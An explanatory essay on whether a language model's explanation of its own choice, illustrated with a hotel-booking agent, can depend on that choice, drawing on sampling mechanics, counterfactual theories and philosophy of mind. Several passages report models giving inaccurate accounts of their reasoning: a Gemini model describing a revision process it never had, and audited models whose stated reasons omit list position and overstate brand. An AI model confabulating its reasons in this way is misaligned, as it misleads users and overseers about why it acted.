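# Counterfactual dependence and AI systems' reports about their own choices

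## The question and the terms it needs

A self-report is a statement that a speaker makes about itself. Language models, the AI systems that generate text in chatbots and software agents, readily produce self-reports. If a user asks one why it recommended a product, it will give reasons. People disagree about how much those reasons tell us. On one natural view, a report of a choice is informative only if it depends on the choice, so that a different choice, or a choice made on different grounds, would have led to a different report. A sceptic can object that the inputs to a computer program determine everything it does, so nothing about its choices could have been different.

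A travel agent built on a language model receives two hotel listings. Hotel A costs $210 a night and is on a quiet side street. Hotel B costs $160 and is above a bar. The model picks A. When the traveller asks why, it replies, "I weighed quiet against price and chose A because it was quieter. I could have chosen B."

The two hotels are invented, but *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for booking agents, uses the same kind of task with pairs drawn from 179 real New York hotels. Each hotel has ten attributes, including price, star rating and review score but not noise, and the benchmark presents each pair to the model in both orders.

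The traveller's reply contains four claims.

- **Alternatives.** B was open to the model, and not merely printed in the prompt.
- **Reasons.** Quiet made the difference, rather than, say, A's place at the top of the list.
- **Deliberation.** A weighing of quiet against price took place, and the choice came out of it.
- **Self-knowledge.** The speaker knows all this from its own case, in a way that the traveller, who sees only the listings and the answer, does not.

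Any of these can fail while the others hold. Training might have given the model a fixed preference for quiet streets, so that quiet made the difference without any weighing. Or the model might have weighed the two and then explained its choice by guessing what travellers like to hear.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of several models, provides some evidence for the claim about reasons. It compared how often the models' stated reasons mentioned each attribute with how much that attribute influenced their choices. Over 35,223 stated reasons, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 depending on the model (1 would be perfect agreement). Position in the list was an exception, accounting for 4.1% of the total influence on choices but appearing in at most 0.7% of the reasons. Conversely, one model mentioned brand in 55% of its reasons,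 though brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence. These figures are averages over many choices, so the traveller can't tell from them whether the AI recommended this particular hotel because it was quiet.

### How a language model produces its answer

A language model is a large mathematical function. Training sets its weights, which are numbers that stay the same while the model is in use. The prompt is the text given to the model. Here it contains the two listings, the traveller's request and any instructions the agent's developer added. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

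*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, describes what happens then. At each layer, the network computes a row of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. An operation called attention lets the computation at one position draw on earlier positions, so the row at the last position can reflect everything before it, including the line about the side street. The model compares this last row with a stored row for each token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, to get one score per token. A single run from text to scores is called a forward pass.

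A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature piles the probability onto the leading token and a high one spreads it out. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, four candidate tokens score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The leader gets a probability of 0.637 at *T* = 1, of 0.869 at *T* = 0.5, and of only 0.453 at *T* = 2. The formula has no value at *T* = 0, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the top token every time.

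At higher temperatures, the software samples a token. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a stream of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same stream. After choosing a token, the software adds it to the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text. A forty-word explanation takes several dozen passes.

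The network generates the explanation in the same loop as the choice. When the traveller asks why, "Hotel A" is already part of the text. Each new pass can draw on those words and, through attention, on what the network computed at the earlier positions. A reader can't tell from the explanation's wording which of the two it came from.

Before anyone sets the random seed, a run is a draw from a distribution, so the model might pick A in eighty runs out of a hundred. Hydari and Iqbal write the output as a function of the weights, the prompt, the sampling rule, the seed and the details of the arithmetic, which together determine it completely. They argue token by token. Two copies of a model that begin with the same text and the same seed compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and therefore pick the same token. Their texts still match, so the next token matches as well, and so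 on to the end of the answer. In this report, a system is *fixed by its inputs* when its output follows in this way from its weights, its prompt and, where it samples, its random seed. Sampling alone won't persuade the sceptic, because the seed determines which tokens are sampled.

In deployed systems, however, a user who sends the same prompt twice at temperature zero may get two different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers.

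Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect in a small model with half a billion weights. Processing a text in a batch of 32, rather than alone, changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. At all 62, the two leading tokens were nearly tied. Processing the text alone a second time changed nothing. Even a small rate adds up over a long answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, before the researchers applied a remedy in training, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one token between the batched and unbatched runs.

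The arithmetic is still deterministic. The server's load adds one more input, which the user can't see. If A and B were nearly tied, that input could have decided between them, and a reply that credits the quiet street would then have left out the deciding factor.

### Definitions

A *counterfactual conditional* is a sentence about what would have been true if something had been different, such as "If hotel A had been the noisy one, the model would have picked B." Philosophers disagree about what makes such a sentence true.

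These sentences describe *counterfactual dependence*. One thing depends on another if it would have been different had the other been different. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the idea that a cause is "something that makes a difference", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out his definition. If two events both happened, the later one causally depends on the earlier one if it would not have happened without it. Lewis adds that the events must be distinct, so that neither is part of the other. For example, you would not have said "hello" loudly if you had not said "hello", but saying it did not cause you to say it loudly.

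Lewis also rules out backtracking, which means reasoning from a change in an event to a change in its past. On his standard reading, we hold the past fixed and change only the event in question. This matters for reports because a choice and its explanation can share a cause. Suppose the words "quiet side street" in the prompt's listing lead the model to choose A and also, by a separate route, to write a later sentence about quiet. Backtracking would make the explanation depend on the choice, because if the model had not picked A, the listing must have been different, and then the explanation would have been different too. On the standard reading, the listing stays the same and only the choice changes. If the sentence about quiet would still have appeared, it doesn't depend on the choice, however well the two match.

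According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, *determinism* is true of a whole world when the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes the way things go thereafter. People often confuse determinism with fatalism, the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. They also confuse it with predictability, although a deterministic world might be too complicated for anyone inside it to predict. A language model whose inputs fix its computation is deterministic on a small scale, whether or not the physical world is deterministic. Even so, often the only practical way to find out what the model will output is to run it.

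*Introspection* is the capacity to learn about one's own mental states. Traditional accounts describe it as immediate, meaning that it doesn't rely on outside evidence, and privileged, meaning that nobody else has the same access. Other philosophers and psychologists doubt both features and hold that people read their own minds much as they read other people's. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding definition that doesn't require consciousness. Under this definition, a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

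*Confabulation* is a sincere-sounding account of one's reasons that does not come from the process it describes. Comșa and Shanahan give an example from late 2024, in which they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times while revising, which it had no means of doing. They argue that it was most likely imitating the way human writers talk about their work, since its training data contained many such accounts. This single response from an older model illustrates the term but is little evidence of how often current systems confabulate.

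### The sceptical argument

The following argument reconstructs the doubt about the hotel reply. The wording is not any one critic's, and "valid" here means worth relying on as evidence about the choice.

1. A report of a choice is valid only if it would have been different had the choice, or what caused it, been different.
2. A system fixed by its inputs could not have chosen differently.
3. So no report of a choice by such a system is valid.

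Premise 1 is plausible. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct whenever the room is at 20 degrees, but nobody learns the temperature from it. Comșa and Shanahan require a causal link between state and report, which is close to this premise, although they don't share the sceptic's conclusion. Premise 2 is appealing because of how models generate text. A model run a thousand times with the same weights, prompt, seed and arithmetic picks hotel A every time. If the world is deterministic, a similar premise might apply to human choices too, which is why the debate about free will is relevant to the traveller's question.

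Premise 1 is about what *would* have happened if the choice had been different, while premise 2 is about what *could* have happened. To reach the conclusion, 3, from these premises, the sceptic has to assume that if a system could not have chosen differently, nothing is true about what it would have reported if it had, or at least nothing that could satisfy premise 1. We can test that assumption by asking whether a fixed system supports counterfactuals at all.

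Another difficulty is how much premise 1 requires. A tape recording of the hotel reply fails the premise because it plays the same words whatever the listings contain. A vast table that pairs every possible prompt with a suitable reply would produce different words for different listings, but whether it satisfies the premise depends on whether the premise also requires something of the process that produces the words.

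Premise 2 and the reply's claim about alternatives both depend on whether the system could have chosen otherwise. The answer depends largely on what "could" means.

The remaining questions return to premise 1, because a system that can meet a condition may still not meet it in practice. The first is whether the quiet street made a difference to the choice, which tests the premise's clause about causes and the claim about reasons. The second is whether the report depends on the state it describes, which tests the premise's central requirement and the claim to self-knowledge. Experimenters can test for this dependence in a model's reports of its preferences and in its predictions of its own choices. They can also check whether an explanation depends on what happened inside the network or only on the words "Hotel A" on the page. The last question concerns the claim about deliberation. If the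 model wrote out its reasoning before it answered, we can ask whether different reasoning would have led it to a different hotel.

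## Why fixed behaviour still allows counterfactual dependence

The sceptic's second premise, that a system fixed by its inputs could not have chosen differently, can mean that no other choice could follow from exactly these inputs (determinism), or that the same choice would have followed even if something had been different (insensitivity). Determinism doesn't imply insensitivity, because a system fixed by its inputs computes a function, which gives one output for each input but can give different outputs for different inputs. For example, doubling a number is deterministic, but the result depends on the number.

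Take a toy version of the travel agent. It gives each hotel a mark between 0 and 1 for quiet and another for cheapness, and then computes

score = 0.7 × quiet + 0.3 × cheapness.

Hotel A has marks of 0.8 and 0.2, so it scores 0.62. Hotel B has 0.3 and 0.9, so it scores 0.48. The chooser picks A, and will do so every time it runs on these listings. But if A's mark for quiet had been 0.5 instead of 0.8, A would have scored 0.41 and the chooser would have picked B. The hotels tie when that mark is 0.6. With the original listings but the two weights swapped, B would have won by 0.72 to 0.38.

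The program could also print whichever attribute most favoured the chosen hotel. On the original listings, quiet adds 0.35 to A's lead and cheapness takes away 0.21, so the program prints "quieter". If A's quiet were 0.5, it would pick B and print "cheaper". The program's inputs fix its output, yet its report would have been different if the grounds for its choice had been different. So determinism alone doesn't imply the sceptic's conclusion. Insensitivity might, but this program is sensitive to changes in its inputs. We can only tell whether a language model is too by checking what it does in other conditions.

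The sceptic could reply that this only compares different runs. The original run, with its original listings, had to end in A, so perhaps there is no fact about what would have happened if that run had ended in B. The two leading accounts of counterfactuals both imply that there can be such a fact.

### Nearest possible worlds

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) assumes strict determinism for the sake of argument. He evaluates counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. "If P had been true, Q would have been true" holds if some world where both P and Q are true is more similar to ours than any world where P is true and Q is false.

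Whether a counterfactual is true on this theory depends on what counts as similar. Lewis's main example, which he takes from an objection by the philosopher Kit Fine, is "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." If the button works and nobody could have stopped the launch, the sentence seems true. But a world where Nixon presses the button and the signal dies in the wire is much more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war, so the theory seems to make the sentence false.

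Lewis answers by comparing four worlds where Nixon presses the button. The first matches ours exactly until shortly beforehand, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to our laws of nature. Lewis calls this a small miracle. Everything then follows our laws, and the missiles launch. The second world has no miracles, so it differs from ours throughout its past, because two worlds that obey the same deterministic laws are either alike at all times or never exactly alike. In the third, another small miracle stops the signal, but traces remain, such as a fingerprint on the button and a recording of the click. In the fourth, a vast number of miracles removes every trace.

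Lewis wants the first world to count as closest, so he ranks the criteria for similarity to get that result. Avoiding large, widespread violations of law comes first, then keeping the largest possible region of exact match, then avoiding small local violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. He is open about starting from the counterfactuals we accept and working out the standard of similarity that would make them true.

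On this account, both kinds of claim about the chooser make sense. For "if A's quiet had been 0.5", the nearest world matches ours until somebody's finger lands on a different key while entering the listing. The program then runs as usual and picks B. Determinism helps here, because only one choice follows from the new mark. For "if the chooser had picked B from these same listings", the small miracle happens inside the machine. For example, a bit might flip in the memory that holds the choice. The program would never do this by its own rules, but there can still be a fact about what it would print next. So even if a system could not have chosen differently, it doesn't follow that nothing is true about what it would have reported if it had. (Whether the system was *able* to choose differently is a separate question.)

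Lewis's ban on backtracking applies to this standard reading of counterfactuals, and he accepts that people sometimes use another. For example, someone might argue that Jim is too proud to ask Jack for help after a quarrel, so if Jim asked today, they would not have quarrelled yesterday. Lewis thinks this reasoning is legitimate in a special context, but that we soon return to holding the past fixed.

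Some philosophers doubt that Lewis's priorities for ranking possible worlds explain the direction of counterfactual dependence. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* considers a rival rule that bans miracles from the closest worlds whenever the supposition is causally possible. This rule solves the Nixon problem, because no miracle can stop the signal, but it requires the past to differ. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes, Lewis's analysis fails to make later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way around. These objections threaten Lewis's explanation of the direction of dependence, but they don't suggest that determinism removes the dependence.

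### Interventions and structural equations

The second account, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, starts from manipulation. If C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the right way as "surgical", meaning that any change in E must come about only through C. Giving patients a useless drug isn't a surgical change to the amount of drug in their bodies, because they may still recover through a placebo effect. Any process with the right causal structure counts as an intervention, even if no human is involved.

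A structural equation model makes this precise. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes. For the chooser with its extra line of code, the equations are:

- score of A = *w*₁ × quiet of A + *w*₂ × cheapness of A, and likewise for B
- choice = the hotel with the higher score
- report = the attribute that most favours the chosen hotel

To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken another value, we replace that variable's equation with the new value, keep all the other equations, and solve. Setting A's quiet to 0.5 changes A's score, the choice and the report. Setting the choice to B changes only the report, which becomes "cheaper". The scores stay at 0.62 and 0.48 because they come before the choice. This method rules out backtracking without ranking possible worlds.

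That last intervention also shows that a report can depend on a choice without depending on the reasons for it. The report would have been different if the choice had been different, which is one way of meeting premise 1. But "cheaper" would have been a false explanation, because we imposed the choice of B while the scores still favoured A.

Lewis hoped to define causation in non-causal terms. The interventionist account can't do this, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Pearl and Woodward accept this limitation. They want to clarify causal claims, not to reduce them to something else. The limitation matters little for a language model, because its developers have the program and can read the equations from it. However, those equations relate weights and activations, and none of them has a variable labelled "quiet". Researchers have to find out which activations, if any, correspond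 to that variable.

The interventionist account and Lewis's theory usually yield the same results, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* gives a case in which they seem to yield different ones. Suppose that C causes E both directly and through a large number of intermediate events, and we ask whether E would have happened if none of the intermediate events had. On the interventionist account, it would, because we remove the intermediate events but leave C in place, and C still causes E directly. On a natural extension of Lewis's theory, it would not. Keeping C while blocking every intermediate event takes a separate miracle for each one, whereas removing C takes only one miracle, so the nearest world without the intermediate events is one without C.

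Language models can have this structure because attention lets the words "quiet side street" influence the final position along many paths. A researcher who suppresses some of those paths wants to know what the model would do with the same words still in the prompt. Under Lewis's ranking, the closest world might instead be one where the listing never mentioned quiet, so the interventionist reading is more useful for experiments on a network's internals.

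### Adding randomness

If the chooser samples its answer, the temperature formula from the previous section turns its scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.1, the chooser picks A from the original listings with probability 0.80. The table gives results for some other cases.

| | Pick without sampling | Chance of A at temperature 0.1 | Chance of A at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original listings | A | 0.80 | 0.53 |
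| A's quiet cut to 0.7 | A | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| A's quiet cut to 0.5 | B | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Weights swapped | B | 0.03 | 0.42 |

Randomness need not make a machine's choice more responsive to its options, though people sometimes hope it will provide the openness that determinism seems to rule out. In the table, a higher temperature makes the choice vary more from run to run but depend less on the hotels. Cutting A's quiet to 0.5 lowers the chance of A by 47 percentage points at a temperature of 0.1 but by only 5 at a temperature of 1. If the choice were made by tossing a fair coin, it would vary as much as possible and would not depend on the listings at all.

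Moderate sampling does reveal effects that don't show up under a strict rule. Lowering A's quiet value to 0.7 doesn't change the choice without sampling, but at a temperature of 0.1 it lowers the chance of choosing A from 0.80 to 0.67. That effect still comes from the scores, so if quiet didn't affect them, the choice wouldn't depend on it at any temperature.

### What would this run have chosen?

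The probabilities describe what happens over many runs. The traveller has only one run, which picked A, and might want to know what that run would have picked if A had been noisier. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) stress Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals. Intervening on a system and sampling again gives a new outcome, unrelated to the old one. A counterfactual about a past outcome has to keep the random part of that outcome the same.

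They use a technique called the Gumbel-max trick. For each option *i*, the sampler draws a separate random number *g*ᵢ from a bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the option's score *z*ᵢ divided by the temperature *T*, and picks the option with the highest total:

choice = the option *i* with the largest value of *z*ᵢ / *T* + *g*ᵢ

Over many runs, this produces exactly the same probabilities as the usual formula. But now the random numbers are separate from the scores, so we can change the scores without changing the random numbers.

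Suppose the draws were 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. At a temperature of 0.1, the totals are 6.7 for A and 5.0 for B, so the chooser picks A. If A's quiet had been 0.5 and the draws had stayed the same, the totals would have been 4.6 and 5.0, and this run would have picked B. Now suppose A's draw were 1.6 instead. A would win by 7.8 to 5.0 on the original listings and by 5.7 to 5.0 on the changed ones, so that run would have picked A either way.

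If nobody recorded the draws, the outcome gives partial information about them. Since A won, B's draw can't have exceeded A's by more than 1.4. If A's quiet had been 0.5, A would have won only if its draw exceeded B's by at least 0.7. Of the runs A won, it would have won 41% again, and B would have won the other 59%. Ravfogel and colleagues use this kind of inference to work out what an altered model would have written in place of an existing text.

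In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues keep the actual draws instead, by storing the state of the random number generator at every token. Reusing the original seed isn't enough, because a run that restarts partway through a text would match draws to the wrong tokens. They had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses everything. Then they changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same draws. The new story followed the old one closely for a few sentences, but it ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. The draws were the same, so the different ending came from the change of name.

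In another test, the same model invented census records in which men and women had the same median income, so comparing the medians would have missed how income depended on sex. With the random draws held fixed, most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men.

Besides using the Gumbel-max trick, we can hold a draw fixed by reusing the random number in the previous section's sampler, which lays the options along a line from 0 to 1 and draws a single number. Suppose hotels A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the number is 0.78, which falls in B's stretch. If a change to the listings makes the probabilities 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25, the same number falls in C's stretch, even though B's probability rose the most. If C had come first on the line and B last, every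 number that had picked B would still have picked it. The Gumbel-max trick rules out such switches because, with it, the choice can move to another option only if that option's probability has risen by a larger factor than the original choice's.

Chatzi and colleagues find this property attractive because it keeps the counterfactual text close to the original. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that it is a bias, useful for some purposes and not for others. He points out that many samplers have the property and can give different answers. He also argues that it would be odd to rely on the details of the real sampler. If the software took its seed from the clock, the answer to "what would the model have said to a different prompt?" could depend on when the question was asked. He prefers to treat the sampling as truly random, in which case the original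 outcome has no bearing on what a different prompt would have produced, and one can find out by running the model on the new prompt.

For the hotel run, Beckers's method gives a 67% chance of B, compared with 59% on the Gumbel-max method. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel-max method always makes the token that actually occurred more likely in the counterfactual case, and the gap illustrates this. Across all samplers that would produce these probabilities, the chance of B can range from 59% to 83%, so the question about this run has no single answer until we specify how the sampler works. But the run would probably have switched under any of them, which is enough to show that the choice depended on quiet.

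### Three changes to a language model

Researchers can ask at least three counterfactual questions about a language model's choice: whether it would have changed with a different prompt, a different internal state or a different random draw. A report about the reasons for the choice needs answers to the first two questions.

If a model's claim "I chose A because it was quieter" is true, then, at least in simple cases, the model would not have picked A if the prompt had said "busy main road" instead of "quiet side street". Anyone who can run the model can test this by changing the prompt. One changed choice isn't strong evidence, though. The story about Captain Maeve shows that a model's output can depend on details that give it no reason to change, so a researcher should also try edits that ought not to matter, such as changing the hotel's name.

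Some counterfactuals change the model's internal state and keep the listings the same. For example, would the model have picked B if its activations had represented A as noisy, or if it had given less weight to quiet? In the toy chooser, this means overwriting a score or swapping the weights. In a language model, one way to make such a change is steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations. Steering is a real-life version of Lewis's small miracle, relative to the network's own rules, because it produces a state that the weights and prompt alone would not have produced.

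The listing can cause both the choice and the explanation, so to test a self-report we have to hold the listing fixed and change the state between the listing and the choice.

It is hard to make such changes without altering anything else. Ravfogel and colleagues tested an edit to the weights of GPT-2 XL, an older model, that was meant to make it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris and used the edited model to generate counterfactual versions with the same random draws. Only 54.6% of the new sentences mentioned Rome, and other details often changed as well. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to a Pope Hadrian, and the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108. If a researcher steers a model and its explanation changes, the steering may have affected the explanation directly,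 rather than through the change the researcher intended.

With the same listings and scores, the toy chooser picks B in one run out of five at a temperature of 0.1, so another random draw could have led to B. This rate shows the traveller how much luck was involved, and it would undermine a claim that the model was bound to pick A. But it doesn't show whether quiet mattered. Quiet may still be what made A the likely choice, and a coin toss would produce B even more often, although quiet has no effect on a coin toss.

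## Recordings, lookup tables and unused structure

A tape recording of the hotel reply does not meet the condition in the sceptic's first premise, because it would mention quiet even if the model had picked B. But when the model has just chosen A for its quiet street, the recording matches a live reply word for word, and both are true.

It can seem odd that something that never happened, such as the model picking B, should affect what a system is doing now or how much weight its reports deserve. Philosophers of mind have argued about this for decades, mostly in debates over whether running the right program is enough for consciousness. One difficulty is that almost any object can be made to match a single run of a program.

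### Matching one run

The philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's argument and replies to it.

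Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing a rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can therefore divide its history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven distinct one-minute stages, *s*₁ to *s*₇, and compare it with an automaton that alternates between two states, X and Y. If "X" stands for the rock's being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and "Y" for its being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆, then the rock goes through XYXYXYX, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, because we can label each stage of the rock's history with the state the automaton is in at that step.

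If running the right program is enough for having a mind, it follows that a rock has one. *Computation implementation cognition* points out another odd consequence, which is that a single brain would implement infinitely many programs and so have every possible mind at once. (Researchers who look for a program's variables inside a neural network face a related problem if they put no limits on the labelling.)

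Chalmers replies that an implementation has to support counterfactuals, meaning that the system would move from any given state, however it got there, to the correct next one. The rock fails this test because slightly different surroundings could have changed its sequence of states, and because nothing in it corresponds to the transitions that the automaton didn't use in this run. Putnam's labels describe only a *trace*, the series of states on one occasion, but a program also determines what would happen on other occasions.

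Chalmers proves that any object, even a rock, implements every automaton without inputs if it has a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it. He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they can't branch. To implement an automaton with inputs, a system must also be ready to respond correctly to inputs it doesn't receive. He writes that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it would not be a cognitive system.

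### A table of answers

A system can respond correctly to every input and still lack the process that its words describe. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write each one as Block's Aunt Bertha would have.

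The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it isn't intelligent. That dispute matters less for a report of deliberation, because such a report is about the process.

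When the machine receives the two hotel listings, it finds a conversation that continues "Hotel A". When the traveller asks why, it finds the line "I weighed quiet against price and chose A because it was quieter." Different listings would have led it to different lines, and if somebody had overwritten its answer with "Hotel B", it would have found a conversation that gave reasons for B. Its report therefore depends on its choice, as the sceptic's first premise requires. But the machine never weighed anything. Perhaps a programmer did while writing the list, and the reply describes the programmer's reasoning. So dependence on the choice isn't enough to support a claim about deliberation, because the report also has to depend on a process of the kind it describes.

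Chalmers's conditions for implementing an automaton face a similar problem. An object with a dial and a record of all its inputs can meet them for any automaton that gives the same outputs as the object for the same inputs. Take a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero whatever the result. A device that just outputs zero would also implement that program if it had the record and the dial. Chalmers solves this by dividing each state into parts. Each part must have its own region in the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. By this standard, a device that runs the toy chooser from the previous section needs a separate region for each hotel's score, and its choice must depend on what those regions hold.

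A language model can't be a complete table of this kind. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, far more than the number of weights in any network. But the model might have learned a stock answer to a common question, such as why it chose a hotel.

### A machine with idle parts

Chalmers's conditions make unused transitions part of what it takes to run a program. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already argued that this causes trouble for computational theories of consciousness. He considers three claims:

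- Any machine that runs a certain program on certain data has a certain experience, such as a toothache, while it does so.
- A system has no experience unless it performs some non-trivial computation.
- What a system experiences at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

Maudlin argues that these can't all be true. He starts with a machine called Klara that runs the program. Klara can be made of anything, but Maudlin pictures clockwork. Its memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. The machine moves from trough to trough, reading each one and sometimes filling or emptying it.

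He then looks for the simplest machine that could produce the same result from the same data. He first rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. If she visits one twice, he puts a second trough at the later position and connects the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same value. A simple arm can now sweep from left to right, filling some troughs with a hose and hitting rods that open the drains of others. It makes every change that Klara would have made. But the arm's movements don't depend on what the troughs contain, so it is like the recording of the hotel reply, and Maudlin says that it isn't really computing anything.

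To restore the counterfactuals, Maudlin adds a float to each trough and a stationary copy of Klara for each step. Each copy is ready to continue from its own step, but a wooden wedge chained to the float jams its gears. If a trough has the wrong contents when the arm arrives, the float moves and pulls out the wedge, and that copy takes over while the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. Olympia does what the program requires whatever the troughs contain, so by the first claim it has the toothache when it runs on the original data.

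On the original data, however, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still. The only activity is the arm's sweep (and the release of a latch on each float), which would be the same without the copies. By the second claim, the arm alone has no toothache. By the third, two systems with the same activity must have the same experiences, so Olympia both has and lacks a toothache.

Maudlin considers smaller changes to answer the objection that connecting so much machinery must change the activity somehow. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, touching nothing, so that the gears would jam again if the wedge came out. Or the chains could rust until they would snap if pulled. Either change destroys the counterfactuals without changing anything in the run. He compares this to removing pins from a pinball table when the ball never comes near them. The ball takes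 exactly the same path, although other shots would now go differently.

Maudlin also applies the point to brains. He considers two recordings of every neuron in someone's brain that show exactly the same pattern of firing, even though a connection that played no part in either pattern broke between the two recordings. He argues that, on the computational theory, the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second, which he finds incredible.

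### Deleting unused branches

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) makes a similar argument against Chalmers's reply to Putnam. He observes that a program with inputs stops branching once we fix the inputs. On the original hotel listings, for example, the toy chooser always follows the same path and never reaches the code that prints "cheaper".

Bishop considers a robot that looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour, and supposes that running its program gives it an experience of red. He then deletes, one by one, the branches that the program doesn't take, until the robot can only go through one fixed series of states. If counterfactuals matter to experience, the experience of red must fade or vanish along the way. But each deletion removes only code that the robot wasn't going to run. Bishop finds it implausible that this could affect what the robot experiences,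 so he concludes that the last robot has the same experience as the first. By Putnam's labelling, a rock can match the last robot's run, so the rock would have the experience too. Bishop takes this as a reason to reject the theory that running a program can give a robot experiences.

Chalmers objected that the last robot, unlike the first, is insensitive to its input. Bishop replies by imagining that the link from the first robot's camera breaks, so that the memory that normally holds the camera's picture always holds a red square. The robot no longer responds to its surroundings, but its program reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same.

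This reply is weaker than the deletion argument. The faulty robot still has all its branches, and would respond differently if the picture in its memory changed. Chalmers had already made a similar point about people who have lost the use of their senses. Their brains would still respond to stimulation further in, for example at the optic nerve, so they still have the sensitivity he requires, which the robot with deleted branches has lost.

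### Replies

Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin's reasoning would also show that a computational theory of multiplication is impossible, which nobody would conclude. Suppose a machine of tanks and hoses multiplies numbers, but one of its inputs is always zero. Its output is then always zero, so a simpler machine that just empties its tanks would do the same things. The first machine counts as a multiplier only because it has idle parts that could handle other numbers.

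She distinguishes performing a particular calculation, which depends on what the machine is doing now, from running a program, which also depends on what it would do with other inputs. She likewise distinguishes having a conscious state from being a conscious system. On her view, Maudlin's arm has the experience but isn't a conscious system. She also accepts that if the wind blew the leaves in her garden into a copy of her brain state on waking, the leaves would briefly have the matching experience. This removes the contradiction by giving up the claim that experience requires a non-trivial computation. The reply won't appeal to someone who adopted the computational theory to avoid attributing experiences to leaves.

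Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep the link between experience and computation without relying on idle parts. He explains computation in terms of the dispositions of the implementing material, meaning how it tends to behave. The activity of computing then depends only on changes in the material's own properties. A system can also run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. For example, if the toy chooser lost its code for printing "cheaper", it could still count as running its program on the original listings.

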